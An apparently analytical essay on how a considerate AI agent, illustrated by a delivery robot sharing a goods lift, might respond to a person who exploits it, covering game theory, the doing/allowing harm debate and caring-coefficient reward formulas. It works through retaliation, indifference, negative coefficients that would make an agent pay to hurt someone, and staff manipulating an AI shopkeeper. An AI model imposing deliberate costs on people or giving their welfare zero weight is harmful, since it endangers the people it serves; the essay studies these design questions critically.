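# Withdrawing Consideration or Imposing Costs: How an AI Should Respond to People Who Defect

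## Consideration, defection and the possible responses

A considerate AI agent gives some weight to the interests of the people around it, as well as to its task, when it chooses what to do. "Agent" here means any AI system that acts with some independence, from a delivery robot to a language model that runs a shop. Consideration makes such a system safer to live with, but some people will take what it gives and offer nothing back, and an agent that never responds gives them no reason to stop. It could respond by doing less for them or by deliberately making them worse off. In a fair number of cases, these two responses are hard to tell apart.

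### Why agents consider others

The case for consideration starts with what engineers leave out of their instructions. Many AI agents learn by reinforcement, in which a designer writes an objective that scores outcomes and the agent learns whatever behaviour scores highest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns its score by moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the score includes no penalty for breaking it. The designer can add one, but the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else nobody thought of would need penalties too. An objective about one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, and an agent that pursues it will accept a large disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on its task.

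In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) pointed out that robots will often share their space with humans and animals, and that designers will struggle to list in advance every way of hurting them. One alternative is to include other people's interests in the agent's objective. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) did this by multiplying the future reward that others can expect by a "caring coefficient" and adding the result to the agent's own reward.

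Their garden example shows how the coefficient changes an agent's behavior. Three agents walk to an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses a garden, whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. An agent with a coefficient of 0 for the owner walks through the garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 takes the longer way round. With a coefficient of 10, the owner's loss of 20 points weighs as much as 200 of the agent's own, so the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps other walkers out as well.

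Trampling the garden is an example of indifference, which gives the owner's interests no weight. Going round it is an example of restraint, which means avoiding damage that the agent's own actions would cause as a side effect. The fence is an example of protection, a form of help that guards a person against harm from other sources.

Being considerate can also require only a small sacrifice. In another of their simulations, two agents need the only key to a workshop. If one selfishly keeps it, the other can't finish its job and ends on −123 points. The first agent loses only one point by returning the key, which raises the other's score to −33. The researchers chose those numbers, but the pattern is familiar from shared kitchens. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) later applies the idea to a robot chef in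 a student dormitory, which should clean up after itself and not finish the milk.

### A robot at the goods lift

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building and shares the only goods lift with the staff. The lift has room for either the robot or a person with a trolley. The robot lets people go first, even when it reached the doors before them. It steers round their loading bays, the marked patches of floor where each of them sorts goods, although cutting across would often be quicker. When it notices a hazard, such as a puddle by the doors or a badly stacked pallet, it warns whoever is heading that way. Giving up its turn is help, because it leaves the other person better off than if the robot had done nothing. The warnings are protection, and keeping out of the bays is restraint.

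Most of the staff return the courtesy and wave the robot in once it has waited through a ride or two. Dana, however, has noticed that the robot always yields, so she pushes in every time. On a busy morning she sends up three trolleys in a row while the robot waits with other people's parcels. She is defecting, because she takes the benefit of others' cooperation without doing her own part. This is a minor wrong, and plenty of people would do the same to a machine.

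Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) studied nearly the same situation in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*. They had 335 people take part in an online encounter with a delivery robot at a lift too small to share. Earlier research had found that most people expect service robots to be submissive and therefore put themselves first when they come into conflict with one.

### Why people exploit an agent that always yields

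Game theorists model Dana's temptation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. In the standard version, both score 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also uses these scores. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so two players who each reason correctly end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which two cars meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. Both get through if both slow down, but a driver who expects the other to slow down does better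 by pushing on, and if both push on, both have to stop. The lift fits the model only roughly, but in the model a player who defects against someone who always cooperates scores 5 in every round and never has a reason to change.

People do seem readier to exploit a machine than a human. Karpus and colleagues used a trust game in which the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who then either shares (70 each) or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Among Americans in the second role, 75% shared with a human who had trusted them and only 34% with an AI. Fear of being cheated cannot explain the gap, because the first player had already moved. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could easily be chance. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, and the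 Japanese at 2.5. So the tendency is not universal, though *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) treats lower cooperation with artificial partners as a recurrent finding, known in the field as the "machine penalty".

Steady kindness may not be enough to win people's cooperation. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and exchanged messages with their partner before each choice. Some had human partners. Others had AI agents built on GPT-4, now an old model, with a cooperative, selfish or "fair" persona. When students knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, those paired with agents that always cooperated were significantly less cooperative than those paired with humans. Those paired with fair agents, which usually cooperated but sometimes broke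 a promise to do so, cooperated about as much as those paired with humans.

That is decent evidence against unconditional cooperation, but weaker evidence about what to do instead, because each agent got a new partner every round and could never respond to one who had exploited it.

The clearest case outside the laboratory is a small shop in Anthropic's office, which the company had one of its Claude models run. Staff talked the model into giving them discount codes, and it gave away goods, including a tungsten cube. The shop mostly stopped losing money with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, but *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shopkeeper's eagerness to please still made it "a mark" for some of the staff. The company suspects that training a model to be helpful leads it to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Many of these customers were trying to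 break the shop for fun, so their behaviour is a poor guide to ordinary shoppers, but any service open to the public will have some customers like them.

The problem may also grow, because Dana's colleagues can see how quickly her trolleys go up. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that if rules oblige AI systems to cooperate with every individual user, "their exploitation may become the rule". It cites a model in which some agents have fixed habits and the rest of the population adapts. Once the fixed agents seemed cooperative enough, the others cooperated less.

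The best-known remedy is to make cooperation conditional, which is possible when the same players meet repeatedly. The simplest such strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of computer programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second, and tit-for-tat won both. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, free of envy and simple. Knight and colleagues got the surviving programs running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. They also found that the original entrants suited it unusually well, and that several lesser-known programs do well against more varied opponents or when players sometimes make the wrong move by accident.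 Tit-for-tat is therefore a sensible default, but it has not been proven to be the best policy.

Tit-for-tat gives the robot less guidance than it seems to, though, because the prisoner's dilemma has only one way to defect. When a player stops cooperating with a defector, the defector's score drops from 5 to 1, and the scores don't distinguish between withholding a favour and inflicting an injury. The robot's problem at the lift is mostly how to choose between those two responses.

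### Four ways to answer Dana

The robot could do any of these:

1. It stops yielding to Dana. If it reaches the lift first, it goes in first. This is withdrawal of help.
2. It stops warning Dana about hazards, while it goes on warning everyone else. This is withdrawal of protection.
3. It stops avoiding Dana's bay and drives across whenever that is quicker, scattering her boxes if they are in the way. This is indifference.
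4. It holds the lift on another floor so that Dana has to wait. This is an imposed cost, a loss that the robot brings about on purpose because she defected.

Used without a qualifier, "withdrawal" means ending some or all help and protection because the person defected, but keeping restraint. For example, a robot that has withdrawn from Dana still goes around her boxes.

Some machines already yield less, though their makers did not design them to retaliate. Futurism reported that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, made its cars "confidently assertive" because their earlier caution had caused disruption. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) describes a system that defends a car's right of way against drivers who cut in and adapts to each driver's style; its designers have tested it in simulation. However, participants in the study by Babel and colleagues accepted the robot less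 when it entered the lift first. They were more willing to let it go first if the researchers had led them to expect an assertive robot and it then asked politely. Almost none of them had dealt with a robot before, and attitudes may soften with experience, but a designer should not assume that Dana will see the change as fair.

Withdrawing protection is harder to rank. It belongs to the milder family because the robot does nothing to Dana and only keeps quiet. But holding the lift delays her by a minute or two, while she could break her wrist slipping on a puddle the robot didn't mention. A rule that ranks responses only by kind will therefore sometimes treat the more harmful response as the milder one.

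Indifference carries a different risk. Although it sounds neutral, it can lead the robot to harm Dana when that helps with its task. Bussmann and colleagues simulated a robot that shares a room with a wandering cat, where either can injure the other in a collision and an injured cat leaves the room. The more selfish they made the robot, the more often it injured the cat. The robot had not been trained to dislike cats, but injuring the cat removed the only danger in the room, and the cat's welfare did not count against doing so. This is a toy world, with results averaged over five runs, but the same reasoning applies to the lift case. The robot's deliveries go faster when Dana is elsewhere. If her interests have no weight, and blocking her bay with spilled boxes keeps her busy for ten minutes, then the robot has a reason to spill them, and Dana would find it hard to tell this from revenge.

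This is why "the robot should just stop considering her" is a dangerous sentence. One listener takes it to mean that Dana waits her turn like everybody else, while another thinks she loses the warnings too. An engineer who works with caring coefficients may reasonably set Dana's to zero, and she then loses the bay, the courtesy and the warnings, because all three depend on that number. The robot would value Dana's losses for their own sake only if her coefficient were negative, and Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set the coefficient to diminish another's wellbeing on purpose. But setting it to zero can do much of the damage, even if the designer intends no harm.

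A designer who prefers withdrawal to imposed costs must therefore ask whether the milder response deters enough and whether the rule avoids permitting harm to people. A response deters Dana if she expects it to outweigh what she gains by defecting. If she loses only a courtesy that she was never owed, she may still benefit from pushing in. Some withdrawals cannot deter at all unless the robot announces them, because nobody notices a missing warning. A permission to stop considering defectors can also stretch, in code or in its maintainer's mind, from the queue to the puddle to the boxes in the bay. The robot will sometimes apply it to someone it has misjudged, as it would if Dana were rushing medicine to the fourth floor.

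## When stopping help counts as doing harm

A rule that lets the robot stop looking after Dana needs a limit, and the obvious one is that the robot may let her come to harm but may not harm her. Most people already think about harm this way. Philosophers call this the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) started the modern debate. Foot later remarked that few of us think it as bad to buy a winter coat with money we could have given to charity as to murder someone for the price of the coat.

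The limit works only as well as we can distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Driving through Dana's boxes is plainly doing harm, and staying silent about a puddle seems to be allowing it. It is harder to classify a case where the robot has put a warning light beside the puddle and then switches it off.

### Foot's four relations

Foot thought of a harm as the end of a sequence of events and asked how the agent is related to that sequence. Suppose a loaded trolley rolls into Dana.

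- The robot *initiates* the sequence if it pushes the trolley and starts it rolling.
- It *sustains* the sequence if the trolley was slowing to a halt and the robot nudges it on.
- It *enables* the sequence if it takes away a crate that would have stopped the trolley.
- It *forbears to prevent* the sequence if it could have blocked the trolley and stays where it is.

On Foot's account, initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm, while enabling and forbearing to prevent are ways of allowing it. Enabling counts as allowing even though the robot has to move the crate, because Foot did not equate doing harm with acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a survey that Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh revised in 2025, gives her example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up.

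The philosopher Warren Quinn described a case that is difficult for this scheme. A helpful man usually sees to his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies. The man let his neighbour die, but it is odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before the man left. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, answers that it doesn't matter whether the danger began before the man left, so long as the harmful sequence is independent of him. This answer also fits the robot, which, like the man, has made itself part of the reason someone is safe. However, Woollard concedes that Foot never explained what makes a sequence "appropriately independent" of an agent who could have stopped it.

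### Why "it would have happened without me" fails

An engineer will probably prefer a simpler test, but it can classify harm the robot did as harm it allowed, and vice versa. Under this test, the robot allowed the harm if it would have happened without the robot, and did the harm otherwise. The test looks easy to compute and gives the right answer for the puddle.

In one of Shelly Kagan's examples, a king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The brother refuses and he starves. Had the elder brother never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test counts the new king as having killed his brother, when he only let him die. The test would also wrongly count the robot as harming Dana every time it took its own turn in the lift, because she would have had the lift to herself if the robot weren't in the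 building.

Frances Howard-Snyder's example shows the opposite error. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The victim would have died without Franz, so the test implies that Franz did not do the harm, though he is obviously guilty. The same could happen with a fleet of delivery robots, where the test would let each one drive through Dana's boxes because another was about to. Woollard traces the error to the assumption that whoever does or allows a harm must make the difference to whether it happens. Someone can cause a harm even if it would have happened without them.

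Imagining the robot switched off, instead of absent, doesn't work either. Alan Donagan proposed something like this for people, asking what would have happened if the agent had not intervened in the course of nature. But a robot that loses power while rolling towards the boxes may hit them anyway, and that doesn't excuse a robot that had power and didn't brake. We could instead ask what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, but Kagan pointed out that this removes the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because a person who watches a stranger drown could also have chosen differently.

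That last version appears in formal work on AI. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) divides definitions of harm into causal and counterfactual ones. Under a causal definition, a decision harms someone if it causes her harm. Under a counterfactual definition, it harms her if she would have been better off without it, so keeping quiet about the puddle harms Dana just as tripping her would, while Franz harms nobody.

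### Rights and imposition

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow it when that contribution is an inaction. If the robot delivers a parcel while Dana slips, it is acting, but the delivery explains her fall only by explaining why nobody warned her. The robot's failure to warn her is the more direct contribution, so the robot allows the fall. On this account, Franz still does harm, because he contributes an act of torture whether or not Hans is waiting.

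Quinn made an exception for objects that carry out someone's purpose. Suppose a train is taking you to rescue five people when you see a man on the track. You could stop the train, but you let it continue because you want to reach the five. Quinn thought you kill the man, even though you never moved. The weak point is that Quinn left the word "action" more or less unexplained. Jonathan Bennett asked why failing to help shouldn't count as an action too.

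Both Foot and Quinn based the moral difference between doing and allowing harm on rights. A negative right is a right against interference, and a positive right is a claim to aid. Doing harm conflicts with negative rights, which are harder to override. Quinn defended this ranking by arguing that if others may injure you whenever they stand to gain more than you lose, you have no real say over your body, and it belongs to the community. Howard-Snyder granted that some rights may have to take precedence, but objected that Quinn's argument would equally support favouring rights over the upper half of the body.

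Woollard (2023), in *The New Trolley Problem*, sets out a theory meant to fill that gap. When you do harm, your behaviour imposes on what belongs to someone else, which Woollard calls causal imposition. When morality requires you to prevent harm, another person's need imposes on what belongs to you, which Woollard calls normative imposition. A laptop isn't really mine if anyone may use it whenever they like, or if I must type out strangers' work whenever they would gain more than I lose. So for anything to belong to us, even our own bodies, we need both protection from harm and some freedom not to help. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of the book in which Woollard developed the theory, found this its most convincing part.

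Under the theory, the designer asks what belongs to whom instead of what caused the outcome. If the robot gets to the lift first and takes a turn, it takes nothing that was Dana's, though a test based on action alone might count this as doing harm because the robot's action makes her wait. The boxes do belong to her, and holding the lift on another floor is more like that case, since the building provides the lift for everyone who works there and the robot isn't using it.

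Woollard also tries to say exactly when behaviour reaches another person. On this account, it does when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from the behaviour to the harm. Positive facts, such as the robot pushing the trolley and the trolley rolling, are substantial. Negative facts, such as the absence of a crate in the trolley's path, normally are not, so they break the chain. But a missing barrier does count as substantial if it belonged to the victim, or if a third party entitled to do so had set it aside for the victim's protection. An absence also counts if it contradicts what everybody takes for granted, which is why the actor who stays at home does harm.

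This clause about expectations could affect whether withdrawing help counts as doing harm. If the robot has warned everyone about every puddle for a year, people may stop looking at the floor, and its silence towards Dana starts to resemble the actor's empty stage. Its silence would then do harm, unless it had told her that the warnings were ending. Blair doubts that expectations can settle whether someone does harm. In one case, a woman tired of car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief crashes and dies. She seems to have done harm, and Woollard can explain why, because people expect cars to have brakes. But if removing brake cables were common in her neighbourhood, the theory would seem to imply that she only allowed the death. By the same reasoning, a company could prevent its robots' silences from counting as harm by making all the robots unreliable. Still, telling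 Dana that the warnings are ending takes little effort and removes the problem in her case.

### Removed barriers

Falling silent is the easy case of withdrawing protection, because nothing has to be taken away. Often, though, the protection is already in place and has to be removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four such cases that philosophers have disagreed about.

- Impoverished Village: through a misunderstanding, your accountant is about to sign away 10% of your income, which would save lives in a remote village. You phone and stop the payment.
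- Hospital: a doctor has just put a patient on a respirator, and the patient will die without it. Five more people arrive who will die unless they get it. The doctor unplugs the patient to save the five.
- Burning Building: a person leaps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. The person's enemy whips the net away.
- Gallows: an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck. Someone pulls the lever.

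In each case, someone's act removes what was protecting a person from death. Yet stopping the payment and unplugging the patient look like allowing deaths, while taking the net and pulling the lever look like killing. Much of medicine depends on how we judge the doctor's act. In *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, Bronner (2018) calls the position that a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment lets the patient die the "Standard View". Bronner defends it against the usual criticisms but also lists several problems that its supporters have yet to address.

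Quinn and Bennett treat every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm happens through something the agent did. They therefore need to explain why the phone call to the accountant doesn't seem like killing villagers. Quinn said "special amendments" might accommodate some withdrawals of aid, but he never supplied them.

Samuel Rickless follows Foot and treats all these cases as allowing harm. On this view, the enemy's malice distorts our judgment of Burning Building, and a passer-by who moved the net to save five others would merely let the first person die. Rickless excludes Gallows because nothing threatened the man until someone pulled the lever. Ordinary guns are a problem for his view because, as Jonathan Schaffer noticed, pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet by removing a barrier. Rickless could presumably treat guns the way he treats the gallows, but his view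 would then rely heavily on exceptions.

Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry with Gerhard Øverland treat removing a barrier to harm as a separate category. Hanser calls it "preventing people from being saved" and considers it morally equivalent to allowing harm, unless the thing that would have saved the victim belonged to someone other than the agent. Hall thinks much depends on who has a right to the barrier. Barry and Øverland place removing a barrier between doing and allowing harm. They think an agent must sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. Barry and colleagues also found in experiments that ordinary people treat removing a barrier as different from both.

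The remaining option is to say that some removals are doings and others are allowings, and to find out which. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, picked out three factors:

1. whether the person who ends the aid or protection is the person who provided it;
2. whether the aid or protection is self-sustaining or requires more of the agent;
3. whether it is operative or as yet inoperative.

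Removing a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if the agent provided the barrier and it either needs continued support or is not yet working. Otherwise, removing it does harm. An enemy who removes a safety net that he did not provide therefore kills the person it would have saved. A donor who takes back his own money before it reaches a village merely allows harm, as does a doctor who withdraws a respirator that he provided and that needs continued support.

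McMahan also described a firefighter who moves the net himself to catch two people about to fall from another building, and classed this as allowing harm. The net stands without help, so the verdict must depend on the net not yet being operative. Evidently, a barrier can be inoperative in McMahan's sense even when the person it would save is already falling.

Someone like Rickless will say that we judge the two cases differently only because we like the firefighter and dislike the enemy. Woollard therefore keeps the motive fixed. A man moves a net away from someone to save his wife, Violet, from a second fire. Woollard thinks he may do this if the net is his own, because he is then letting the other person die, but not if the net is the other person's, because he is then doing harm. Malice cannot easily explain this difference, which also shows why ownership keeps coming up in the debate.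 But Woollard admits that if the man moved his own net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call it murder, though they would not say that of someone who had refused to put the net there. Taking protection away can therefore seem worse than never offering it, even when both are ways of allowing harm.

The Gallows case is still a problem for McMahan's factors. If the executioner owns the trapdoor, the man is held up only as long as the executioner's property stays in use, so the factors may imply that pulling the lever merely allows him to die.

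### A warning, a light and a guard rail

Suppose Dana is walking towards a puddle and the robot says nothing. Foot, Quinn and McMahan would all call this allowing harm, because the robot has removed no barrier and simply does not prevent her fall. The one reservation is that she may have learned to expect a warning.

The warning light is harder. The robot installed it, so McMahan's first factor favours allowing. If the light runs on the robot's own battery, it is not self-sustaining, and switching it off merely allows the fall. If it has its own battery and will stay lit until morning, the answer depends on whether it is operative. Judging by the firefighter's net, a light Dana hasn't yet seen is probably inoperative, and one she is steering by is operative. On McMahan's view, then, the same act could be doing harm or allowing it, depending on the light's power source and Dana's position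 in the corridor. That may be the right account of our concepts, but it is a poor rule for a machine whose sensors will sometimes misjudge where Dana is looking. It would be safer for the robot to leave on any light it has lit, which would also protect whoever walks past after her.

Suppose the building's manager has put a guard rail around an open pit, and the robot removes it. Someone else provided the rail, so the robot does harm to anyone who falls in. Woollard's theory gives the same answer, because the manager put the rail there to protect the staff. But McMahan accepts that one agent can act on behalf of another, as when a second firefighter moves the first one's net. If the manager tells the robot to remove the rail, the robot may count as acting for the provider. It would then only be allowing harm, because the rail has not yet stopped anyone from falling. It is hard to believe that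 an instruction could turn doing harm into allowing it, and the case looks similar to the executioner's trapdoor.

All this assumes that the hazard came from somewhere else. If the puddle leaked from the robot, its silence is not simply a case of allowing harm. Jason Hanna discusses a poisoner who has put poison in a teapot that one person drinks from every afternoon, and who can still warn the victim. Keeping quiet would let the poisoning become a killing, though it would not be a second killing. If the poisoner had to choose between giving the warning and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems that the warning should come first, whereas in ordinary cases of allowing harm we would save the five. But the poisoner may not drive over an unconscious person on a mountain road to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink, although someone who must do the same harm to either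 one person or five should choose the one. So letting oneself do harm seems to fall somewhere between doing harm and allowing it.

Ingmar Persson finds this middle position difficult to defend. If a spasm is about to close my finger on a trigger, why should it matter that the cause lies inside my body? Persson thinks that caring especially about one's own violations of rights has an air of "moral self-indulgence". Unruh (2021), in *Letting Climate Change*, argues that such cases are everywhere, and past carbon emissions are one example. A robot that drips water and stacks pallets will produce them every week. Because the hazard is then the robot's own, its warnings don't count as protection it could withdraw.

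### Whether the difference matters

James Rachels thought this kind of sorting had no moral point. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. *Killing and Starving to Death* extends the same view to famine. In the lift case, this view would make withholding a warning as bad as pushing someone whenever the motive and the injury were the same.

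Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, replied that the inference is faulty. It assumes that moral factors add up like weights, so that a factor which makes no difference in the bathroom can make none anywhere. A factor might multiply others instead, and then a single matched pair of cases would not show that it never matters. Frances Kamm disputed the verdict on the pair. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. It is strange to have a firm intuition about such a case, and hers will persuade mainly people who share it.

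Quinn's reply is more useful to a designer. The distinction is about how much justification an act needs, not how blameworthy the act is without it. Police can enter your home on weaker grounds than a neighbour can, but a police break-in without those grounds is, if anything, worse than a neighbour's. Similarly, harming Dana could need a much stronger reason than failing to warn her, even if doing either without a reason would be equally bad. The designer has to decide which reasons are good enough, and Rachels's pair of cases doesn't help with that because neither person in it has a good reason.

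Bennett asked what the distinction between doing harm and allowing it consists in, and why anyone should care about it. Suppose I put salt on a slug and it dies. It would have lived if I had behaved in most of the other ways I could have, so my relevance to its death is "positive". If I fail to move it out of the path of a car, it would have died whichever of most of the available ways I had behaved, so my relevance is "negative". The number of alternatives doesn't seem to matter morally. Bennett suggested that killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid.

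Bennett's count doesn't match what we mean by doing and allowing. Quinn imagined a man, Henry, who stays still while dust settles on a circuit and sets off a bomb. Any movement would have prevented the explosion. Since most of Henry's options would have saved the victim, Bennett has to put his stillness on the positive side, though Henry seems only to let the bomb go off. Howard-Snyder added an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to fire if he hesitates. Nearly everything the first assassin could have done would have ended in the same death, so Bennett's count puts a plain shooting on the negative side. Bennett may have shown only that his distinction is unimportant. But the point about ease still holds. A spoken warning takes the robot almost no effort, so its silence is hard to excuse whether we call it doing or allowing harm.

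McMahan had doubts too, which he raised on the last page of the article that sets out the three factors. He asked whether, in a choice between killing one person and letting two die, the way someone acts on a single occasion can really matter more than the whole of an extra life.

There is also some reason to distrust the intuitions that everyone in this debate relies on. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When one plan would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% took the certain plan. They told other respondents that 400 people would certainly die under the first plan, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group took the certain plan, though the outcomes were identical. People minded a loss more than a missed gain,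 and the wording changed which of the two they saw. Someone could likewise describe the robot as taking away Dana's warnings or as no longer giving her extra ones.

Kamm argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not just a matter of whether we frame an outcome as a loss or a missed gain. In her example, a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of poisonous snakes arrives, and one healthy person is blocking the road. The driver may not run that person over, even though all six stand to lose their lives. Camilla Colombo more cautiously treats the distinction as a heuristic that works well in standard cases and less well in unusual or thinly described ones. Cases of removing a barrier to harm arguably belong to the second group.

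Fiery Cushman and colleagues found evidence that people's moral judgment of a behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. If so, a maintainer who thinks Dana deserved the harm may be quicker to conclude that the robot merely allowed it. That is a good reason to classify the robot's responses before anyone has a particular defector in mind.

### Machines and their designers

Some people already build the distinction between causing and allowing harm into machines, or propose to. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue that a car should minimise harm only within constraints, which they base on negative and positive rights or on differences in people's claims. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological" agent, meaning one bound by moral rules whatever the consequences.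 One article of that constitution treats causing harm as weightier than allowing it. An agent trained on that article would still have to work out whether switching off a light causes harm or allows it. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, warns that giving a system moral rules is a less reliable route to safe behaviour than many people suppose.

Whether the distinction should apply to machines depends on why it matters. Kamm (2020) argued that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can, so any reason based on the victim applies to humans and machines alike. Reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine that has no experiences. Kamm returned to which rights matter in programming self-driving cars in *Rights and Their Limits* (2022).

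Woollard draws a similar distinction using the idea of imposition. A driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is stuck in its path. The car must stop, even though the passenger will then die, because the pedestrian's body belongs to the pedestrian no matter who or what is driving. People are therefore protected against being harmed by driverless cars just as they are against being harmed by human drivers.

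The freedom to allow harm carries over to driverless cars much less well. People have it because their bodies are their own, and a car does not own its body in that way. Geoff Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, but Keeling thinks requiring this would be too demanding. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible. If it were, and the car were empty, Woollard doubts that requiring the car to intervene would be too demanding for anyone, as long as the owner would not be legally liable and the programming was not too difficult. The programmers have to give the car some response to the situation anyway. Passengers would make a difference, because the car would be putting their bodies at risk.

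This counts against withdrawing warnings from Dana. A colleague who is sick of her could say that nobody is entitled to his constant attention. The robot has no such claim to its own attention, and its owner loses very little when it warns her. The owner and the people waiting for parcels lose more when the robot gives up its turn at the lift, because they have a real interest in its time. So for a machine, refusing to yield is easier to defend than refusing to warn, even though both withdraw help.

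It is also unclear who is acting when a machine does something. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves consider autonomous machines more like natural disasters than human agents, because the machines lack beliefs and desires. Christian List thinks such a machine could be an agent in roughly the way a company is. Woollard suspects that existing concepts may not settle the question and that we may need a convention, like the one we already have for ordinary cars. Under that convention, a driver who freezes while the car skids into someone has done harm, even though the driver's body did nothing.

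Delegating an act to a machine should not make it innocent, but Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, takes seriously the "peculiar possibility" that doing so could make some ordinarily impermissible acts permissible. Talbot and colleagues see little difference between killing someone and deliberately deploying a machine that will. Woollard points out that they might not say the same about failing to program a machine to respect someone's rights. Silencing the robot's warnings for Dana falls between these two cases, because the robot does nothing when she walks towards the puddle, but somebody had to write the code that keeps it quiet.

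## How to write withdrawal into an agent's objective

A single number in the robot's code could keep it quiet around Dana. When Alamdari and colleagues introduced caring coefficients, they included a version of the reward function with a separate coefficient for each person, so a designer can lower Dana's and leave everyone else's alone. It is hard to know how far to lower hers, because her bay and her warnings both depend on it.

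### One coefficient for each person

The method relies on value functions. A person's value function, V, gives the total reward that person can expect from a given state of the world onwards. In the basic version the agent does its job first and the others act afterwards. At every step but the last, the agent receives only its own reward, multiplied by a coefficient for itself. At the last step it also receives a share of what it has left for the others:

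α₁ · r₁ + γ · (α₂ · V₂(s′) + α₃ · V₃(s′) + …)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for the step, s′ is the state in which it finishes, V₂(s′) is what person 2 can expect from there, and α₂ is the agent's coefficient for person 2. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, but the experiments set it to 1, so later rewards count in full. The agent rarely knows exactly what a person wants, so each V is an average over several guesses, weighted by probability. A variant for agents that act at the same time adds a share of each person's reward at every step.

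Alamdari and colleagues (2024) kept the equation and let one coefficient cover a whole subgroup. They also suggested giving larger coefficients to those who can expect the least.

Suppose the robot's coefficient for itself is 1 and its coefficient for Dana is w. If w is positive, the robot will accept a loss of k to bring her a gain of G whenever wG is greater than k. It will accept the same loss to avoid causing her a loss of G, because the formula treats a gain and an avoided loss alike. If w is zero, the robot will accept no loss for either purpose.

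If the coefficient is −w, Dana's losses raise the robot's score, and it will give up k points to inflict a loss L whenever wL exceeds k. At −0.1, it would give up five points to make her lose more than 50. It would also hurt her whenever it could do so without giving up any points, and it would continue after she had stopped pushing in, because the formula doesn't include what she did. This behavior follows from the equation, although Alamdari and colleagues ran no experiment with a negative coefficient.

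They do mention a milder use for negative weights, which is to attach one to something another creature can do. In their example, a deer might eat the vegetables, and the agent could keep it out with a fence. A robot could likewise put a negative weight on Dana's pushing in and look for ways to block it. It would still need a positive weight on her welfare, or it might decide that the easiest way to block her is to break her trolley.

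### Why zero is too low

The experiment with the shared workshop key shows how much lies between a low coefficient and zero. Alamdari and colleagues worked out where the first agent's best behaviour changes:

| Coefficient for the other agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
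| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |

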